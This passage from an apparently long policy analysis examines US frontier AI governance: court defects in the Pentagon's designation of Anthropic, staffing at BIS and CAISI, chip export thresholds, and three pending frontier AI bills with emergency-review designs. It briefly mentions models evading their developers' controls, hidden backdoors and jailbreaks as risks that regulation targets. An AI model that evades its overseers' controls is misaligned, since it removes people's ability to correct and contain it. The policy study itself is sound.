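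The two rulings can operate together. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and a military contractor may use it for unrelated business, but the Pentagon may bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on those systems.

### What a better record could have fixed

Several defects in the California case came from things the Pentagon failed to write down before it acted. A record with a good chance of surviving would have included:

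- a technical account of how Anthropic could alter a model the Pentagon was using, or test results showing that its checks would miss a hidden change in a new version;
- an explanation of why milder steps would not work, such as ending the contract, keeping the installed version or testing updates for longer;
- a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence, who was not negotiating with the company;
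- Anthropic's written reply, or a specific reason why the Pentagon could not wait for one.

The government's lawyers did offer one reason why milder steps would fail: ordinary purchasing powers would not keep Claude out of products supplied by subcontractors. This may have been a real gap, but Michael had not mentioned it, so it could not justify the designation. The Pentagon also had time to investigate. It had been negotiating since the fall, and Hegseth threatened the designation a week before he signed it. Still, an honest investigation might not have found a risk specific to Anthropic, given the concession that Claude was no riskier than other models.

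A better record would not have fixed other defects. No statute gives the Secretary the power to ban dealings with military contractors. If Lin is right that section 3252 covers only secret sabotage by an adversary, a fuller account of the contract dispute would not have brought it under the statute. The evidence of retaliation came from the posts and from Michael's own complaints about the press, and officials could have avoided that problem only by having a different reason for acting.

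Unlike the June export-control letter, the designation had no exemption to protect it, and Anthropic won its injunction 27 days after the posts. By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted the company, worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no role in military operations.

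## Staff and technical expertise at the Commerce Department

The Pentagon's designation failed in court in California partly because officials had not written a technical account of how Anthropic could alter a model in use. A frontier AI rule would need that kind of account for each of its thresholds and definitions. At the Commerce Department, BIS, which writes the rules, and CAISI, which tests the models, would do most of the work. Both are small, and BIS has lost many of the people who know how to write technical rules.

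### BIS has lost about a fifth of its staff

GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS's budget roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024. Most of the new positions went to enforcement and to a new office for technology supply chains. Export Administration, the unit that reviews license applications and writes export rules, gained one position over that period.

| | 2013 | 2023 or 2024 | 2025 or 2026 |
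|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $93 million | About $190 million | $235 million |
| Funded positions | 403 | 585, of which 52 were vacant | |
| Positions in Export Administration | 217 | 218 | Nearly a fifth of the staff have left |
| License applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | About 30,500 |

By spring 2026 BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a 19% drop, according to TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. That implies a staff of roughly 430. Those who left include at least 15 licensing officers and the director in charge of semiconductor licensing. Ten of the 12 most senior jobs in Export Administration have changed hands since the start of 2025. The supply-chain office, which wrote the connected-vehicle rule, has lost about half of its roughly 85 people. No other team at BIS had such recent experience of writing a complicated technology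 rule through the ordinary rulemaking process.

BIS hoped to add 100 people by July. In a Senate Banking Committee (2026) letter that month, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked how many employees had left and how many BIS had replaced.

The departures explain only part of the slowdown in license reviews. The average review took 38 days in fiscal 2023, 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025, according to figures in Warren's letter and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. Most of the increase came before the staff losses. The 2025 average leaves out applications that were still pending. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited 76 days on average in the first half of 2025 for licenses to ship chips to allies such as Canada and Japan. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* found much longer waits in a survey of exporters, though the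 sample leaned toward semiconductor companies.

Some of the delay comes from policy. TTNews reported that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, which his predecessors rarely did. A person familiar with BIS's operations denied that this had caused a backlog, and blamed the 2025 government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications. More staff would also not produce rules that Kessler, who heads the agency, does not want. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security," S&P Global reported.

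The proposed BIS budget for fiscal year 2027 would mainly expand enforcement. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress for 370 more enforcement positions, which would bring the total to 669, and for 38 more engineers and other technical experts. ST&R's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* adds that the engineers would decide whether exports need a license and testify in criminal cases. They could also help with rules, but BIS did not give that as a reason for requesting them. GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and could not show how it calculated the number of positions it requested each year.

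### CAISI and its British counterpart

BIS relies on CAISI, which NIST now calls CAISSI, to assess AI models. The center's tasks have grown quickly. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, assessments of foreign models, searches for hidden backdoors, work on standards, and agreements with developers.

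Its budget is small for that list. IFP, a think tank, puts it at $15 million, while Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* gives $10 million for fiscal 2026. If an expert costs $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and overhead, $15 million would cover 50 people and leave nothing for computing.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which also tests frontier models before release, had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, six to nine times CAISI's budget. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, slightly more than the British institute's budget, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Comparing the two institutes somewhat understates American capacity, because the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories also test models. But much of their work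 is classified, and an agency cannot easily use classified results to justify a rule to the public.

CAISI's results may also be getting harder to use. In June, Republican Senator Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd, 2026). However, NIST's website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released ten days before Budd's letter. If CAISI kept its tests of American models private, a regulator that relied on them could lose in court for withholding its evidence.

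### The skills a rule needs

No single office has all the skills for a frontier AI rule:

| Skill | What the rule needs it for | Where the government can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip engineering | Setting limits for chips and computing clusters | BIS engineers, national laboratories, industry advisory committees |
| Model evaluation | Defining dangerous abilities and measuring them | CAISI, outside evaluators, the developers |
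| Security testing | Checking safeguards and the protection of weights | NSA, CISA, contractors |
| Economics | Estimating costs and comparing alternatives | Other Commerce offices, contractors |
| Litigation | Matching the text and the evidence to the statute | Commerce Department and Justice Department lawyers |

An agency can borrow employees from another agency, an arrangement called a detail. It can also borrow people from universities, national laboratories and nonprofits for two years at a time under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but that law does not cover for-profit companies. BIS gets industry's advice mainly through its technical advisory committees, whose members know the products well and often work for companies the rules affect.

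Hiring AI experts is difficult for the department, partly because AI companies pay more. Most federal salaries stop just under $200,000, while Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised research engineering jobs at more than $300,000, excluding equity. Federal hiring has also taken about 100 days on average in recent years, long enough for a candidate to accept another offer. The government can still attract people who want public service or access to classified work. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI was openly recruiting AI experts in March. Job security became a weaker attraction in 2025, when the government dismissed many probationary employees, a group that includes most recent recruits.

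### A weak chip limit and a better one

The 2022 limit on link speed, which Nvidia avoided with the A800, shows how weak technical work can undermine a rule. The A100 exchanges data over 12 links of 50 gigabytes per second each, for a total of 600, which was the limit. To make the A800, Nvidia turned off four of the links and left the processor unchanged. An engineer asked to find the cheapest way around the draft rule could probably have spotted this option from the chip's published specifications. BIS needed almost a year to replace the test.

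The replacement measure, total processing performance (TPP), has lasted longer than the first test. BIS consulted its advisory committees on it. TPP accounts for bit length, so a designer gains nothing by advertising a chip's speed at a different bit length. The TPP figures for individual chips can also be added to give a total for a data center. BIS used TPP again in both of its 2026 chip rules. However, BIS had an advantage when it wrote the replacement, because Nvidia had already shown it where the first test was weak.

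TPP still doesn't measure how fast a chip reads from memory, which limits how fast it can run a model. To produce each new token, a word or part of a word, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. For a model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each, that is 70 gigabytes per token. The H20, which Nvidia designed to fall below the 2023 limits, reads about 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it could produce at most 57 tokens per second for a single user. The H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes per second, which allows at most 48. The H20 is faster at this task although its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's.

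The government left the H20 unrestricted for 18 months after BIS released the 2023 test. BIS's January 2026 rule counts memory bandwidth as well as TPP. A chip engineer can calculate TPP, but only someone who knows how companies serve models to users would see why memory bandwidth should count too.

### Who wrote the November 2026 rule?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement that its rule on renting chips abroad was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for security policy. The legal text does not mention this. BIS issued the rule in its own name and listed two of its own officials as contacts, including the head of its AI and computers division for technical questions.

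The announcement followed months of conflict inside the administration. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, reported that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on November 5, and that Lutnick and Kessler resisted. Their sources said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Lutnick about the delay, which a Commerce spokesperson denied. Lotz (2026), in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, reported that Bessent said on November 13 that several departments had wanted the data-center operator Megaspeed on the Entity List for months but that Commerce "has the pen." BIS filed the 132-page rule three days later.

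It is not public who drafted which parts, when they started, or whether BIS's engineers checked the numbers. The drafters probably began before November 5, since 11 days is very little time for a text of that length. Treasury has relevant experience, because it has long enforced sanctions that depend on who owns a company, and the rule requires data centers to trace their customers' parent companies. But neither Treasury nor the NSC has a licensing staff that works with chip engineers every day.

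The main threshold raises the kind of question such a staff would have to answer. The limit of 12,000,000 TPP, about 758 H100s, restricts how much computing power Chinese companies can use at one time but not how long they can use it. DeepSeek reported spending about 2.8 million chip-hours on V3, or 57 days on 2,048 chips. The same run would take about five months on 758 H100s, so a customer willing to wait could train a model of that size at a single site just under the limit. The drafters may have accepted this because five months is a long delay in AI, or they may have overlooked it. If a commenter raises the point, BIS will have to explain or change the limit, which it says other people chose.

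A rule is not unlawful just because people outside the agency wrote it. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit accepted that a president and his advisers may press an agency for a particular result, as long as the record supports it. A challenger under the APA would look for evidence that the agency had adopted a text it could not explain. ECRA blocks that challenge here, so the burden will fall mainly on BIS's staff and the companies that need their help.

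The staff losses could soon affect licensing. If reviews take 62 days, the 2025 average, data centers that need a license by the February 17 deadline would have to apply by December 17, four weeks after the rule took effect. Their applications will go to the unit that has lost nearly a fifth of its staff.

### What a court would ask of the evidence

To issue a frontier AI rule without ECRA's protection, an agency would need staff who could defend each number in it. Judges defer considerably to agencies' technical predictions, but they check whether the evidence can support the precision claimed. In *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), a federal appeals court struck down a ban on a type of foam insulation. The commission had estimated the cancer risk largely from one experiment on about 240 rats, and the court thought a single study of that size could not support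 so exact an estimate. The commission's statute set a somewhat stricter test than most agencies face.

Model evaluations can include too few attempts to show whether a model meets a rule's threshold. Suppose a rule applies to any model that succeeds in at least 25% of attempts at a set of hacking tasks, and a model succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts. Its score is 30%, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. If it succeeds in 120 of 400 attempts, the score is the same but the range narrows to about 26% to 35%, and the agency can say with some confidence that the rule applies. The larger test needs 20 times as many runs, along with people who can check whether the model failed for lack of ability or because the test was badly set up.

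Staff also have to answer technical objections. A developer might comment that a model fails the tasks alone but passes when it can use ordinary software tools, or that a rival's older model does equally well. Either comment could undermine the threshold, and a regulator without its own evaluators would have to ask CAISI or the developers how to answer it.

### Special hiring authority

Congress can let an agency skip parts of the civil-service process and pay staff more. NIST already has such a power for "critical technical experts," and a pending bill would extend it through 2035, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

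Special hiring authority alone is not enough. In 2014 Congress allowed the Department of Homeland Security to create a separate personnel system for cybersecurity experts, with salaries up to the vice president's. The department did not open it until November 2021 because it first had to design new job categories, tests and pay rules. CAISI would gain more from an authority it could use immediately, and from the money to use it. Even then it could not match AI developers' pay, so short appointments of two or three years may be more realistic than careers. These would bring in people with current knowledge but increase turnover, and staff who started work on a rule that takes four years would leave before it was finished.

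### Outside evaluators

Contractors and nonprofit evaluators can start sooner than new employees, and one firm can serve several agencies. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), however, the D.C. Circuit held that an agency may take facts and advice from outsiders but may not let them make its decisions unless Congress allows it. An evaluator could report that a model succeeded in 120 of 400 attempts, but the agency would have to decide whether that result makes the model too dangerous.

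Independence is a harder problem because evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and many of their staff could work for those developers next. Aviation shows the danger of relying on the regulated company itself. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and one of the planes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. An agency that uses outside tests needs at least a few experts of its own who can repeat some of those tests.

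### AI tools for comments and drafting

The administration has already tried to save staff time with AI. The Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, built a tool to find regulations that agencies could repeal. According to a presentation described in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025), the tool could analyze and answer more than 100,000 public comments and draft the repeal documents. Lawyers would edit the drafts, and agency staff would make all the decisions.

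Sorting comments with AI is probably lawful. The Supreme Court accepted in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that subordinates may sift and analyze evidence for the official who decides, and a program that groups similar comments does similar work. The legal risk is that the program will miss an important comment. Staff can reduce that risk by reading every technical submission in full and a random sample of the comments the program set aside.

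Drafting carries more risk. The Foundation points out that an agency must usually defend a rule with the reasoning it published, so an invented study or a misread comment in the final text could help a challenger show that the rule is arbitrary. Companies also send confidential data with their comments, and staff may not put that data into a tool that could expose it. A developer challenging a frontier AI rule would readily point out that a competitor's model had helped write it.

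Using AI to sort comments would save BIS little time, because a small team could read the few that the 2022 chip rule and the connected-vehicle proposal drew. AI could help more with devising the rules' technical tests, which took much longer. Before publishing a definition, BIS could have a model search for the cheapest design change that would take a chip outside it. In 2022 that search might well have turned up the A800, provided BIS had an engineer who could tell whether the design would work.

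## The frontier AI bills before Congress

In all of these cases the government relied on an old statute, an exemption or a company's cooperation, because Congress has never passed a law on frontier models. By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for one. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

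| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan (D) | Reps. Jacobs and Beyer (D), Rep. Maloy (R) | Sen. Schiff (D) |
| Stage | Revision of a July 2026 bill | Discussion draft, December 2 | Introduced December 3 |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
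| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Binding safety standards and power to block a release | Approval required before any release |

Schiff's bill would in effect put the current informal review into law. The SAFE AI Act would go further. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could require developers to keep a set level of human oversight and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

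The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill on July 23, seven weeks after the draft appeared, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That version aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in force, as do the other two bills. Obernolte has not joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

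### Which developers the rules would cover

The June draft applied only to developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill tied coverage to research and development spending and set heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Spending is the better test. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product, so a revenue test would have left it out.

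Neither test measures how dangerous a model is. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's training run at less than $6 million, although its total research spending was much higher. A regulator with the power to adjust the coverage test could extend it to a small developer with an unusually capable model.

### From a new danger to a binding order

If someone discovered a dangerous ability in a frontier model, how soon the government could order the developer to act would depend on the bill and on whether the model was already public.

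| | Earliest binding order | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Within days, if the emergency power applies | Most other measures start 18 months after enactment |
| MONITOR Act | No order needed for an unreleased model, once licensing is running | Commerce must first set up the licensing system |
| FRONTIER Act | After Commerce acts on a finding of danger | Verifiers have to be in place, and no federal standard defines "too dangerous" |

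The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halts almost immediately after enactment, but only for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger," according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A model that made biological weapons gradually easier to design might not qualify, and the government could then have to wait about 548 days for the rest of the law to take effect. That is longer than the 11 months OpenAI took to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6.

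Under licensing, a developer cannot release a model until officials approve it, so the burden of delay falls on the developer. But Commerce would first have to decide what an application must contain and how to judge it. BIS took 321 days to write the connected-vehicle rule even though most of its legal tools were ready, and a first licensing system for AI would probably take longer. The FRONTIER Act would leave Commerce fewer rules to write, so it could start sooner. But Commerce would then have no published standard to cite when it had to justify each decision to block a model.

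Two other proposals would create only a narrow power to stop a model. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft under which the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

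The 72 hours would start when an evaluator finished an assessment, not when the danger appeared. Because evaluations would be periodic, a jailbreak that emerged just after one could go unreported for months. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. That seems right if the limits also replaced BIS's power to send export-control letters. On Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 flaw, the June shutdown would not have come close to meeting the test.

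### Legal attacks the bills would close off or leave open

All three bills would give the government power to block a dangerous model, which would answer the objection that defeated the CDC and OSHA in court.

| Argument | Where it succeeded | Under a new statute |
|---|---|---|
| No authority from Congress | Eviction ban, workplace vaccine standard, tariffs | Mostly closed |
| No public comment | Foreign truck drivers' licenses | Closed for an order about one model, open for a general rule |
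| Weak evidence or reasons | Pentagon designation, in California | Open, unless Congress bars APA review |
| Retaliation or no chance to respond | Pentagon designation, in California | Open, because the claims are constitutional |
| Fines without a jury | *Jarkesy* | Open if Commerce imposes the fines itself |

A developer could argue instead that Congress delegated too much power with too little guidance, but courts rarely accept this argument. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that lets the attorney general temporarily ban a drug to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety." A law that let regulators stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger would give them about as much guidance.

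The new regulator would sit in the same department as BIS, but BIS's exemption from the APA covers only actions taken under ECRA. The new regulator would therefore have to follow the ordinary APA requirements unless Congress wrote otherwise. Congress could let it issue interim final rules without proving good cause, but would have to say so expressly. In *Asiana Airlines v. FAA* (1998), the D.C. Circuit found that Congress had been explicit enough when it told the FAA to publish an interim final rule and take comments afterward.

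The SAFE AI Act would impose civil penalties, and the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act set its own at $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Since *Jarkesy*, the safest course is for the government to seek such penalties in federal court, where the developer can ask for a jury.

The two bills that rely on outside verifiers have an additional weakness. If Commerce simply adopted a verifier's conclusion, a challenger could cite the D.C. Circuit's 2004 telecom decision against letting outsiders make an agency's decisions.

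The MONITOR Act is the most exposed to a free speech challenge, because developers would need permission in advance. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a board that approved films before theaters could show them. The Supreme Court held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time and must go to court to defend a ban. A licensing law that met both conditions would be safer, though judges might not treat releasing a model as speech.

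### Writing speed into a statute

Congress has dealt with fast-changing dangers before, and older statutes offer four ways to let an agency act quickly without giving up court review.

Congress can expressly let the agency define a key term. The federal overtime law exempts executives and professionals, as those terms are "defined and delimited from time to time by regulations" of the Labor Department. In September 2024, after *Loper Bright*, a federal appeals court relied on these words to uphold a minimum salary for the exemption, although the statute does not mention salary. Two months later, a Texas judge struck down a higher minimum because it made pay matter more than the job duties that Congress had named. A regulator with a similar power to define dangerous capabilities could add a new capability, but it could not expand the term to cover ordinary models.

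Another approach is to put the basic duty in the statute and the technical details in a list that the agency updates. In 1990 Congress listed 189 hazardous air pollutants in the Clean Air Act and let the EPA add more. This approach gives companies a stable duty, but the list can still go out of date. An industry group and New York State petitioned the EPA in 2010 and 2011 to add a solvent called 1-bromopropane. The law required an answer within 18 months, but the EPA didn't add the solvent until January 2022. It was the first addition since Congress wrote the list. A deadline for updating an AI list would need a consequence if the agency missed it, such as a provisional listing.

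The federal pesticide law is probably the best model for emergencies. The EPA can suspend a pesticide at once, before hearing from the manufacturer. The order expires if the EPA does not start formal cancellation within 90 days, and the manufacturer can immediately ask a federal judge to decide whether the order was arbitrary. In August 2024, the EPA used this power for the first time in almost 40 years, against DCPA, a weedkiller that could harm unborn babies. The agency had received the key study two years earlier, so most of the delay came from its analysis and decisions, not from legal procedure.

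Finally, Congress can send every challenge to one court. The 2024 law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the US market allowed challenges only in the D.C. Circuit. TikTok sued that May, the court ruled in December, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, 268 days after President Biden signed it. Naming one court would prevent a split like the one over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. A bill would also need a deadline for the court to decide whether to pause an order, because using a single court would not by itself make review fast enough for a frontier model.

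### A 72-hour emergency review

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, combines several of these ideas in a proposal for a new AI security agency:

1. The agency reviews a credible report of an acute threat within 72 hours.
2. It can then issue a temporary order, which an independent party must validate.
3. It must publish or file a written determination within 30 days.
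4. The order lapses if the agency misses a deadline, and the developer can go to court.

The order would have to fit the problem. A narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and monitoring, while a dangerous ability behind weak safeguards might justify restricting access. Rasser concedes that developers test their own models for months, but argues that an emergency review only has to check one specific claim against the agency's existing results. That seems realistic for a model CAISI tested before release, but much less realistic for one it has never seen. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, but Rasser puts its staff at roughly 30.

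The June dispute shows a gap in this design. Amazon called officials on the evening of June 11. Under Rasser's timetable, the agency could have issued an order by June 14 and would have had until about July 14 to issue a written determination. The government withdrew its actual restrictions on June 30, so it could have obtained Anthropic's commitments and lifted the order two weeks before having to explain it. Congress could close the gap by requiring brief written reasons with every order and a full determination even if the agency withdraws the order. It could also let companies claim limited compensation for an unlawful order, so that a lawsuit would not become moot when the order ended.

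### Can Congress protect the regulator from the president?

Rasser wants fixed leadership terms so that the agency's judgments do not change with each administration. A fixed term protects an official only if the president cannot end it early. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give the single director of the consumer finance agency this protection from removal. The Court left in place *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had allowed it for members of the Federal Trade Commission.

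*Trump v. Slaughter* tests that older decision. President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, in March 2025 without claiming misconduct, although the statute allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Lower courts ordered her reinstated. In September the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to let Trump keep her out while it considered the case, and at the December argument most justices seemed ready to side with him.

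The case makes little difference to the three bills, because they put the regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can fire at any time. It matters more to anyone who prefers an independent commission. Congress would be unwise to make removal protection the main safeguard for such a commission. Written findings, public evidence and court review limit what officials can do even when the president can replace them.

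### Objections and proposed safeguards

The most serious objection is that a president could punish companies he dislikes by blocking their models. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor, perhaps a company his family has invested in. Besides disclosure and court review, it suggests a possible congressional override.

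Disclosure and court review worked in the Pentagon case in California, where the government's own documents helped Anthropic show retaliation. A congressional override would be a limited check because, since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Congress could instead make each order expire unless lawmakers vote to extend it, but then a divided Congress could end a justified order by doing nothing.

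Licensing is also easier to abuse than an emergency power, because officials can hurt a company by not answering its application. The APA lets a developer sue over unreasonable delay, but the model might lose its commercial value before the case ends. Automatic approval if the government misses a fixed deadline would reduce that risk, but it would also let a dangerous model onto the market if an understaffed regulator fell behind.

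A related worry is that companies will capture the regulator. Rasser replies that the current system is already open to capture, since a company's private report to a cabinet secretary set off the June shutdown. The proposed protections include staggered terms, limits on moving between the agency and industry, several competing evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. A developer could still choose a lenient evaluator the next time, so it would be safer for the government to assign evaluators.

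Critics of licensing also fear that only the largest developers could afford to comply. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, answered that the bill covered only the handful of companies building the most powerful models. This protects a startup only until it becomes a serious competitor, when it would face the same audits as Google with a much smaller legal staff. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the audits in the June draft could expose trade secrets. Secrecy rules for evaluators would help protect those secrets, and duties that increase gradually with a company's size would ease the burden on growing startups.

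The remaining objection is that a law would freeze today's standards. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, supports the FRONTIER Act because he thinks it would avoid this. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work," he said in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He wants competing private verifiers to develop the tests, with the government holding them accountable for results. Verifiers could update a test in days, but they might win business with easy tests as well as good ones. The SAFE AI Act would instead let the government set the standards, and Jacobs says the bill "is built to adapt as the technology changes." Rasser would add an expiry date for the whole law, which would force Congress to review it.

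### Prospects

None of the three bills has become law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, and Beyer says its sponsors are taking suggestions from experts and working with the relevant committees.

Any bill this Congress has not passed will die when it ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Hashim and colleagues say Democrats will control. Trump still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). If he vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to override him, and the SAFE AI Act currently has one Republican sponsor. Even if Trump signed the act in mid-2027, most of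 its requirements would not apply until the end of 2028.
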